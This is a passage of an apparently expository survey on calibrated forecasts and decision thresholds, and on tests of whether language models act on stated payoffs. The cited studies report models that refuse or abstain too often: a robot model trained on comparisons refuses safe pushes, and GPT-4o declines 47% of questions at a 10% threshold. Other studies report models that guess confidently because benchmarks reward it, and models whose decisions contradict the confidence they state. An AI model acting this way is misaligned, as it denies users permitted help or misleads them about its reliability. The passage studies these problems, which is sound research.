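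Later methods of this kind give guarantees to every user at once. Over T days, Kleinberg and colleagues bound the expected U-calibration error by a constant times 1/√T, and Hu and Wu bound the expected calibration decision loss by a constant times (log T)/√T. No method can make the expected calibration error shrink this fast against every opponent. These guarantees don't make the forecasts informative. If the opponent decides each day's outcome by tossing a fair coin, no forecast is better than 0.5.

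Calibration decision loss is also hard to measure. Gopalan and Hu note that it can jump when the predictions change slightly, and that estimating it takes a lot of data. A recent alternative considers only remappings that preserve the order of the predictions.

### Why a good Brier score is not enough

A forecaster with a good Brier score can be unsafe to follow, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with a simple sequence. The event happens on half the days, and the forecaster announces either 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time in each case. Her average Brier penalty is 0.20, which is lower than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5.

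Suppose sandbags cost 10 instead of 20, so the householder's threshold is 0.1. With the constant forecast, she puts them out every day and loses 10 a day. With the forecasts that score better, she doesn't put them out when the forecast is 0. Floods come on 20% of those days, so she loses an average of 20 a day on them. She pays 10 on each of the other days, and her average loss rises to 15 a day.

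The Brier score doesn't reveal this harm because it averages over users. These forecasts help everyone with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and harm those with thresholds outside that range, but the total gain is larger than the total harm. For any bounded proper scoring rule, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that score at least as well as the constant forecast but leave some user clearly worse off.

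The Brier penalty has two parts. The first is miscalibration, measured by the squared distance between the forecasts and the true frequencies, and the second is the uncertainty that remains within each group of days. In the example, these parts are 0.04 and 0.16, compared with 0 and 0.25 for the constant forecast. Only miscalibration can mislead a user, and Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is at most twice the square root of the miscalibration part. We can't work out the size of this part from the total penalty alone. If we recalibrate the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.16, and no user does worse than with the constant forecast.

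### One predictor for many losses

Both worst-case measures compare a user with someone who has the same forecasts or fewer. A householder may also want to know whether she would do better with a simple rule of her own, such as putting out sandbags when the river gauge is high.

*Omniprediction*, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, guarantees performance relative to such rules. We choose a set of losses and a set of benchmark rules. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the set, its users can process its predictions to do at least as well as the best benchmark rule, up to a small error. The developer trains the predictor once, without knowing which loss a user will have, and each user later processes the predictions for her own loss. A user with a utility table does this by choosing her best response, and a user with an improper loss does it by applying the report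 function.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the gauge is high on 20% of days, and floods come on 60% of those days and 5% of the others. Floods then come on 16% of all days, so a constant forecast of 0.16 is calibrated. With that forecast, the householder never puts out sandbags and loses an average of 16 a day. If she ignored it and put out sandbags whenever the gauge was high, she would lose an average of 8 a day, with 4 spent on sandbags and 4 lost to floods that come when the gauge is low.

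A stronger property called *multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups of cases, as well as overall. If the forecasts are calibrated both on high-gauge days and on low-gauge days, best responding to them does at least as well as the gauge rule under every utility. The earlier proof applies to each set of days that share a gauge reading and a prediction p. The gauge rule takes one action on all of those days, and the best response to p is the best single action because the frequency on those days is p.

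Hartline and colleagues point out that comparing predictions with their own remappings is a special case of omniprediction. The three guarantees therefore differ mainly in the alternative:

| Guarantee | The user does about as well as someone who |
|---|---|
| Low U-calibration error | Best responds to the overall frequency every day |
| Low calibration decision loss | Best responds to the recalibrated predictions |
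| Omniprediction | Follows the best rule in a chosen set, which may use other information |

With an omnipredictor, users don't need a separate model for each loss, so they can change their utilities without training a new one. It may still do worse than a good rule outside the comparison set.

### A calibrated forecast can be the worse choice

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give an example in which choosing the forecast with the lower calibration error is a mistake for everybody. It rains on half of all days. One forecast is always 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. The other is 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and is always right on those days. On the remaining 1%, it is 49% when the true frequency is 51%, and vice versa.

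The second forecast is miscalibrated, but everyone with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1 does better with it. Someone with the householder's payoffs would protect herself every day under the constant forecast and lose 20. Under the second, she would protect herself on about half the days and lose 10.1. The umbrella carrier would be right on 99.5% of days instead of 50%.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing two forecasts by the *informativeness gap*, the largest payoff advantage one has over the other across all decisions of a standard size. Here the gap is about 0.49 in favour of the miscalibrated forecast and zero in the other direction. Two existing measures, suitably scaled, are special cases of the gap. U-calibration error compares a forecast with the overall frequency, and calibration decision loss compares it with a recalibrated copy of itself. In many real comparisons the gap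 would be positive in both directions, so the choice between forecasts would depend on who the users are.

### Responding to the worst case

If the householder has no record to recalibrate from, she may still know how far off the forecasts can be. Suppose the true frequency is always within 0.05 of the forecast, and today's forecast is 0.18. The chance of a flood is then between 0.13 and 0.23, and her choice depends on how she defines the worst case. If she wants to minimize her largest possible regret, she should leave the sandbags in the shed, because she then risks a regret of at most 3, compared with 7 if she puts them out. If she wants to maximize her lowest expected payoff, she should put them out, because that payoff is −20 with sandbags and −23 without them.

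Rothblum and Yona studied a version of this problem based on regret. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, use the lowest expected payoff instead. They also replace the limit on each error with *partial calibration*, which means that the forecasts pass certain calibration tests but may fail others. A cautious user looks for the rule with the highest expected payoff in the worst case that the tests allow.

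Kiyani and colleagues prove that under the best such rule, the user best responds to an adjusted probability, which may differ from the forecast. For each forecast, this probability is the true frequency in the least favourable case consistent with the tests.

Take the earlier example in which the forecast is 0.05 on 60% of evenings, 0.15 on 30% and 0.5 on 10%. Suppose the householder knows only that the average forecast, 0.125, matches the overall frequency of floods. In the worst case the forecasts tell her nothing about which evenings are dangerous, so the adjusted probability is 0.125 every evening and she never puts out sandbags. These are her average payoffs:

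| Rule | All forecasts true | Worst case, only the overall average right |
|---|---|---|
| Best respond to the forecast | −9.5 | −14.5 |
| Never act | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Always act | −20 | −20 |

If she best responds to the forecast, the worst case is that every flood comes on an evening with a low forecast. She then pays for sandbags on evenings without floods and still suffers all the flood damage. If she never acts, she avoids paying for sandbags on top of the damage, but she loses 3 an evening if the forecasts are true.

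*Decision calibration*, a weaker condition than full calibration, is enough for her to go back to the plain best response. It requires the average forecast to match the frequency of floods both on the evenings when the forecasts lead her to act and on the evenings when they don't. In the example, floods must come on half of the evenings with sandbags and on 8.3% of the others.

Her average payoff from best responding is then −9.5 in every case the condition allows, because an action's average payoff over a group of evenings depends only on how often floods occur in that group. The condition allows the case where all the forecasts are true, and no rule based on the forecasts does better than −9.5 in that case, so no rule has a better worst case. Kiyani and colleagues prove this for any number of actions and outcomes, and show that it still holds when the forecasts pass further calibration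 tests.

This guarantee is weaker than the one from full calibration. Suppose floods never follow a forecast of 0.05 but follow 25% of forecasts of 0.15. The forecasts are still decision calibrated for the householder, but she would gain 1.5 an evening on average by also acting at 0.15, and she has no way of knowing this. A neighbour with a threshold of 0.1 acts on different evenings, so he needs a separate test, though one predictor can pass the tests for many users.

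Decision calibration is most useful when an event has many possible outcomes, because the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues also tested a cautious rule on two data sets. The rule relied on a weaker property, which comes from training a model on squared error. It did better than plain best responding when they changed the data in a way that preserved this property, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

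### Randomising near the threshold

Even tiny errors can cause large losses if they fall at a user's threshold. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecast that gives a 50.01% chance of rain before every dry day and 49.99% before every rainy one, so the umbrella carrier is wrong every day. The householder has the same problem if floods come on 20% of days and the forecast is 0.1999 before every flood and 0.2001 before every dry day. She puts out sandbags before every dry day and never before a flood, and loses 36 a day on average. If the forecast were 0.2 every day, she would lose only 20.

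Moving each of these forecasts by only 0.0001 would make them calibrated. Hartline and colleagues call the average movement needed the *distance to calibration*. It is at most twice the *smooth calibration error*, which is calculated using only functions that change gradually. Both are small here. But an exact best response changes abruptly at the threshold, so a small distance to calibration doesn't protect the householder.

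She can protect herself by adding a little random noise to each forecast before responding to it. If she adds a number drawn uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, she puts out sandbags on about half the days of each kind, and her average loss falls from 36 to about 20.2. When the forecasts are accurate, the noise does little harm, and her expected regret is never more than 0.125, because the noise can change her action only when the forecast is within 0.01 of her threshold, where both actions have nearly the same expected loss.

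Choosing how much noise to add involves a tradeoff. Noise of size s makes each forecast wrong by roughly s, but moving a forecast by ε then changes the chance of acting by only about ε/s. The sum s + ε/s is smallest when s = √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that, with suitable noise, predictions at distance ε from calibration have an expected calibration error and a calibration decision loss of at most a constant times √ε. They also prove that no method of processing each prediction in this way can improve on that rate.

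With a distance of 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, so the guarantee is much weaker than the small distance suggests. It also leaves information unused, since someone who knew the pattern in the householder's forecasts could act at 0.1999 but not at 0.2001 and lose only 4 a day.

### Inherited and re-tuned thresholds

A threshold that suits one version of a model may not suit the next. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past a fragile object. The model gives probabilities for twelve outcomes, including nine hazards in which the cube falls or the object is hit. The robot makes the push if the total probability of the hazards is at or below a threshold.

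The model was accurate at first, with hazard probabilities that were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Shi and colleagues then trained it further on comparisons between two described outcomes. The judge, a program with access to what had really happened, chose the description that was closer to it. The training used the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an option's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two options' combined score. The scores were the probabilities given by the model being trained.

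An outcome can win many comparisons without ever happening. Suppose a river is low on half of all days, high on the other half and never in between. "In between" is closer to the truth than "low" on every high day, and closer than "high" on every low day. Each of the three descriptions wins half its comparisons, so giving each a probability of one third best satisfies the training objective. Like an improper scoring rule, this objective is optimized by probabilities other than the true ones, and adding more comparisons doesn't correct the error.

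In the experiment, training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation. Shi and colleagues had calculated beforehand that the optimum was 38 points on average. When they used the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for how the judge chose, training moved less than 1.5 points.

To measure the effect on decisions, they valued a successful push at 100, a hazard at −300, and not pushing at 0. If every push without a hazard succeeded, the right threshold would be 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. They chose 0.23 for the original model by testing on separate layouts. They compared this *inherited* threshold with a *re-tuned* one, chosen for each model in the same way. The table shows two training runs for each objective. A false rejection is a refusal to push when the true probabilities would allow it.

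| Model | Payoff at 0.23 | False rejections at 0.23 | Re-tuned threshold | Payoff when re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.21 | 1.7% | 0.23 | 13.21 |
| Bradley–Terry, run 1 | 10.26 | 12.8% | 0.46 | 13.37 |
| Bradley–Terry, run 2 | 10.28 | 13.2% | 0.42 | 13.06 |
| Judge's rule known, run 1 | 13.44 | 1.7% | 0.18 | 12.65 |
| Judge's rule known, run 2 | 13.44 | 1.5% | 0.22 | 13.31 |

With the inherited threshold, Bradley–Terry training lost about 3.2 per decision compared with the objective that incorporated the judge's rule. The model assigned some of the misplaced probability to hazards, so the robot refused too many pushes. In one situation the true hazard probability was 20%, low enough to push, but the model predicted 36.7%. Re-tuning the threshold recovered the loss, because the model still ranked situations by risk about as well as before. But re-tuning requires the true outcome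 frequencies, and people use comparisons largely because those frequencies are hard to get.

The size and even the direction of the effect depend on details of the set-up. Four of the twelve outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that has dropped below the table but is also lying on it. When Shi and colleagues removed these and repeated the training six times, about 29 points of probability still went to outcomes that didn't occur, but the average loss of payoff fell to 0.6, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from zero across runs. When they valued a hazard at −900, Bradley–Terry training did better than the alternative by 5 to 6 per decision, because exaggerating the danger now worked as a safety margin. That advantage disappeared when they used sixteen times as many comparisons.

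A new threshold also can't help a robot that has to choose between several pushes. The misplaced probability was spread unevenly over the pushes, so it changed which one looked best. In the original set-up with twelve outcomes, regret from this choice was 4.7 and 5.9 higher in the two Bradley–Terry runs than with the objective that used the judge's rule.

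## Whether language models act on a stated utility

In the robot experiment, the language model supplied only probabilities, and a separate program compared them with the threshold. A developer can instead describe the payoffs to a language model in words and let it make the whole decision. Only experiments can show whether the model then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Many of these experiments use a decision that language models face constantly, which is whether to answer a question or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". Here the event is that the model's answer would be right, p is the probability of that event, and the action is to answer. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, score the result like this:

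| | Answer would be right | Answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, so F = 0. Since M = 1, the threshold is 0/(0 + 1) = 0. A model that maximises its expected score should answer whenever it has any chance of being right, and when it has none, guessing does not lower its score.

### Grading that rewards guessing

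Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. They compare the models to students who guess in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three wrong dates in three attempts.

In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never optimal under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Some response must have a positive chance of scoring 1, and an abstention has none. They also reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

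They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column below gives the average score if a wrong answer costs 1 point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on the usual measure, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8% against 20.2%), so it had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less.

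A benchmark can affect a model even if the model doesn't know how the benchmark works. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, and models that guess score higher. This explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from this selection.

### Two ways to state a threshold

An evaluator who wants a threshold of t can either give credit for abstaining or penalise wrong answers:

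| Rule | Right | Abstain | Wrong | F | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining earns t | 1 | t | 0 | t | 1 − t | 1 |
| A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | t/(1 − t) | 1 | 1/(1 − t) |

F/D equals t in both rows. The first rule becomes the second if you subtract t from every score and then divide by 1 − t, and neither step changes any decision. For a threshold of 0.75, the evaluator can give 0.75 for abstaining or deduct 3 for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that the 2025 paper printed a penalty of 2 for this threshold. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 2/3.

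Kalai and colleagues propose putting the rule in the question itself, so that the model can take it into account. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. These are the average scores when a wrong answer costs 1, which makes the threshold 0.5:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
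| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt stated the rule, and they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. In the last column, the model produced two answers independently and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. This check also made all four less accurate by the usual measure, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to adopt it.

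At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored lower without the check than they would have by abstaining on every question. This means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second.

### Three faults that lead to the same action

A model can answer too often for several reasons, which we can illustrate with the householder. Her threshold is 0.2, and the true chance of a flood tonight is 0.4. Three programs each advise her to leave the sandbags in the shed:

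| Fault | Stated chance, before seeing the payoffs | Stated chance, after seeing them | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor belief | 0.1 | 0.1 | No sandbags |
| Belief moved by the stakes | 0.4 | 0.1 | No sandbags |
| Utility misapplied | 0.4 | 0.4 | No sandbags |

All three give her a regret of 20, but they need different repairs. Recalibration would help the program with the poor belief. If the payoffs move a program's belief, she can ask it for the probability before she mentions them. If the program misapplies the utility, she should take its probability and compare it with 0.2 herself.

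Bad advice or a low score alone doesn't show whether a model has poor beliefs or fails to act on the stated utility. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores at high thresholds to overconfidence, which is a fault in the model's beliefs. But a model with perfectly calibrated beliefs would get the same scores if the threshold had too little effect on when it answered.

### More abstention without attention to the threshold

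Moon tried to separate these explanations by testing 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training. The prompts contained a short factual question and the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a given percentage. Some prompts also had the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

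The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions. The last two rows are for larger models that Moon tested the same way.

| Models and prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small models, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 small models, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
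| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the small models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered that rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were mostly responding to the offer of a way to abstain, but an evaluator who saw only the 91% might think they were applying the threshold.

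Abstention was already 93% at 0.5, so it could not rise much. But the rates for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had room to rise and barely changed. Without the line, the small models abstained 5.5 points less at 0.9 than at 0.5.

A model may also give nearly all its answers less than a 0.5 probability of being right, in which case it should abstain on them at every threshold from 0.5 up. The finished version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at 0.5, and when Moon required it to answer, it was right on only 32% of those. Abstaining was reasonable on average, although some of those answers must have been more likely to be right than others.

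Checking individual questions is a stricter test. If a model's chance of being right doesn't depend on the stated threshold, it should also decline at 0.9 any question it declines at 0.5. Without the extra line, the small models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions over five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across models.

These figures depend on what counts as abstaining. Moon's main grader, a language model, also counted replies that never gave a definite answer. When Moon counted only replies that declined in their first sentence, the share was 32% to 54% for the OLMo 3 models and at most 2.3% for the rest. Moon acknowledges that random choice could produce some of the reversals, and that the stated threshold might change a model's belief.

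The wording of the rule affected the models more than its threshold did. The small models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt expressed a threshold of 0.75 as point penalties, and on 55% when it gave no threshold and just told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

Moon reviews several studies that found that larger models respond partially to a stated utility. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their expected score. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also found that models abstained more at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

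### Telling the model the probability

Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate anything. The prompt included a model's own earlier answer, the probability c that this answer was correct, and the rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

If c is 0.7, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If c is 0.95 or 0.2, changing the threshold should make no difference. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the probability of answering when c was between the two thresholds, and subtracted the reduction when c was outside that range. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.037.

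A model with the right thresholds can still score well below 1 if it is noisy. For one gently sloping logistic curve, the score would be 0.22. But noise doesn't explain the whole result, because the effective thresholds were also wrong. When the stated threshold rose by 0.4, the effective thresholds of the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models rose by only 0.07 to 0.31.

The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models also weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so they may have applied the rule to a different number. The OLMo 3 models relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so a misapplied utility is the more likely explanation in their case, though Moon doesn't claim to have ruled out others.

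When Moon removed the question and the answer and described the choice abstractly, the average score rose to 0.18. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present, yet they are the two models in the table above whose abstention hardly rose with the threshold. A model may therefore be able to compare a given number with a threshold without doing the same for its own answers.

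### Applying the threshold outside the model

If the model misapplies the threshold, a program can apply it instead. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether that answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon then recalibrated these probabilities on questions with known answers and kept only the answers whose recalibrated probability was above t.

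The gain over always abstaining is the share of questions answered times the amount by which the share of right answers exceeds t. These are averages for the 12 small models, when abstaining earns t:

| t | Who applies the threshold | Answered | Right when answering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Model, with the extra line | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | Outside program | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
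| 0.75 | Model, with the extra line | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | Outside program | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | Model, with the extra line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | Outside program | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

The program clearly did better at 0.5, mainly because it answered many more questions. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Even at 0.5, its gain was far below the 0.237 that a program would gain with perfect information about which answers were right.

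These results also depend on recalibrating on suitable questions. The 500 questions came from two collections, TriviaQA and PopQA. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of questions, did worse than always abstaining, and scored 0.071 below the models' own decisions with the extra line. The program applied the threshold correctly, but recalibrating on TriviaQA had made its probabilities too high for PopQA. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the program abstained too often but still beat the models' own decisions by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5.

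Moon also trained OLMo 3 to apply the threshold itself, using examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. When trained on examples at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds absent from training. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5%.

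### The same decision as a threshold, two costs or a bet

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports more favourable results for nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models make decisions about events in the world, not about whether their own answers are correct. In one domain, the model decides whether to test a patient for kidney disease. In another, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and decides whether to vote against a given player. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result.

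Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each domain and asked for 16 outputs per case. Three were judgements of probability, one was a decision with no stated payoffs, and the other twelve were decisions with each of four thresholds (33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%) stated in three equivalent ways. For the householder's threshold of 20%, they would tell the model that it should act if the probability is above 20%, that a false negative is 4 times as bad as a false positive, or that acting is a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

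They then assumed that a single number for each case, z, underlies all 16 outputs. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief and assumed that the log odds of acting rise linearly with the log odds of z. The fitted threshold is the value of z at which the model acts half the time. Because they tied the scale of z to the probabilities the model states, they could compare the fitted threshold directly with the one in the prompt.

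For the most capable models, one number per case was enough to predict held-out outputs. Given two cases with different outputs, the prediction ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, the probability the model stated in reply to a single question provided over 90% of this predictive power. In the weaker models, the stated probability predicted decisions less well.

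Smolin and Wilder report fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had the thresholds closest to those in the prompts, and the framing hardly changed them. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less closely and used different thresholds for equivalent framings, often a higher one for bets. The higher threshold isn't necessarily an error, because risk aversion would also raise the threshold for a bet.

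This method can't distinguish a model that misapplies the stated utility from one whose beliefs change with the stakes. If a model raises its probability of kidney disease whenever the stated utility penalizes missed cases heavily, it tests more patients, and its fitted threshold falls just as if it had misapplied the utility. The method also doesn't show whether the model's beliefs are accurate, since a model can act consistently on a poor belief.

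A model may also lack a single belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The probability a model gives in one conversation may therefore differ from the belief it acts on in another.

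### Beliefs that change when the payoffs appear

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured shifts in models' beliefs separately from errors in applying utilities. They tested three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, all small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

The researchers described 200 cases from 20 public data sets in ordinary prose. In one, a student has passed none of her first-year courses, and the event to predict is that she drops out. The researchers first asked the model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning payoffs, and averaged its answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same facts along with the costs of both errors, and asked for a probability and an action. If unneeded support for the student costs 100 and failing to prevent her from dropping out costs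 1,000, the model should intervene when the probability that she drops out is above 0.091.

The difference between the two probabilities shows how far the payoffs moved the belief, after allowing for random variation between repeated answers. The researchers then checked whether the action was the best response to the second probability, which the model gave in the same reply as the action, so this check doesn't penalise a model for a belief that has moved.

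When the prompt asked only for a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Random choices would contradict it half the time. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share fell to between 5% and 8% for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the other three.

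With the short prompt, mentioning payoffs also shifted the models' stated probabilities by between 0.16 and 0.24, beyond random variation. A shift of that size could raise a flood probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and lead the householder to get sandbags she doesn't need. Asking for written reasoning didn't reliably reduce the shift.

### What training repaired

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the best response to it. This teaches a model to be consistent, but can't correct a poor belief, because the examples don't include what happened.

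Six models learned to give only the probability and the action. After this training, all six contradicted themselves less often, and about as rarely in new subject areas as in familiar ones. They had more trouble with new descriptions of the payoffs. The eight descriptions fell into four types, including protective measures, hedges or bets, and abstract cost ratios. Models trained without one of these types still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions of that type.

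The belief shifts fell to between 0.02 and 0.12 and showed the opposite pattern. A new description of the payoffs added at most 0.02 to the shift, while a new subject area doubled or tripled it. This is some evidence that keeping a belief steady and applying a utility are separate skills.

Models trained to write out the calculation were generally the most consistent. The largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar descriptions. But with an unfamiliar type of description, three of the six trained models did worse than untrained versions of the same models that were asked to reason in writing. They may have learned to do the calculation for particular layouts rather than how to find the two costs in any text.

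The researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how long an intervention takes. Without both costs there is no threshold to apply, so the model should decline to decide. Untrained models with the short prompt correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time, but they still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases that included both costs. The best results came from using one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision. For five of the six base models, this pair got the whole task right 88% to 99% of the time.

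### Stated confidence and inferred utilities

Other recent studies compare what models say with what they do. Pal and colleagues (2025) found that models' confidence doesn't match their actions. According to Moon, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that abstention rates barely changed when the stated penalty did, but that applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores. This suggests that the stated confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer. Yamin and colleagues, summarising the work on leading models, describe them as fairly coherent but imperfect decision-makers.

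*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for treating a probability as the belief behind a model's choices. First, if acting is the better choice when the event happens, a higher probability must never make the model less likely to act. Second, the probability must include all the information about the event that the model's choice reflects. For example, if a model gives many patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, but tests those who turn out to be ill more often than those who don't, it must have used information that the 0.3 left out. Smolin and Wilder, who use both conditions, found that the stated probabilities of capable models usually left out little such information.

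Researchers have also begun to infer models' utilities from their choices, as we did for the householder when we didn't know her payoffs. This is useful when nobody has stated a utility, as in Smolin and Wilder's plain decisions. But it requires knowing the belief the model acted on, and a probability taken from another conversation may differ from that belief.

Suppose a model applies the householder's payoffs correctly, so it recommends sandbags when it puts the chance of a flood above 0.2. Asked only about the river, it estimates the chance at 0.1. When it also reads about the possible damage, its estimate rises to 0.25, and it recommends sandbags. An observer who relies on the earlier estimate of 0.1 would infer a threshold of at most 0.1 and conclude that the model treats a miss as at least 9 times as bad as a false alarm, when the true ratio is 4. Using 0.25 instead, the observer would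 correctly infer a ratio of at least 3.

Asking for the probability and the action in the same reply avoids this mistake, but the model may then adjust the probability it states to fit the action it is about to recommend. Its choices would look consistent with its stated probabilities, and an error in applying the utility would look like a change in belief caused by the stakes.
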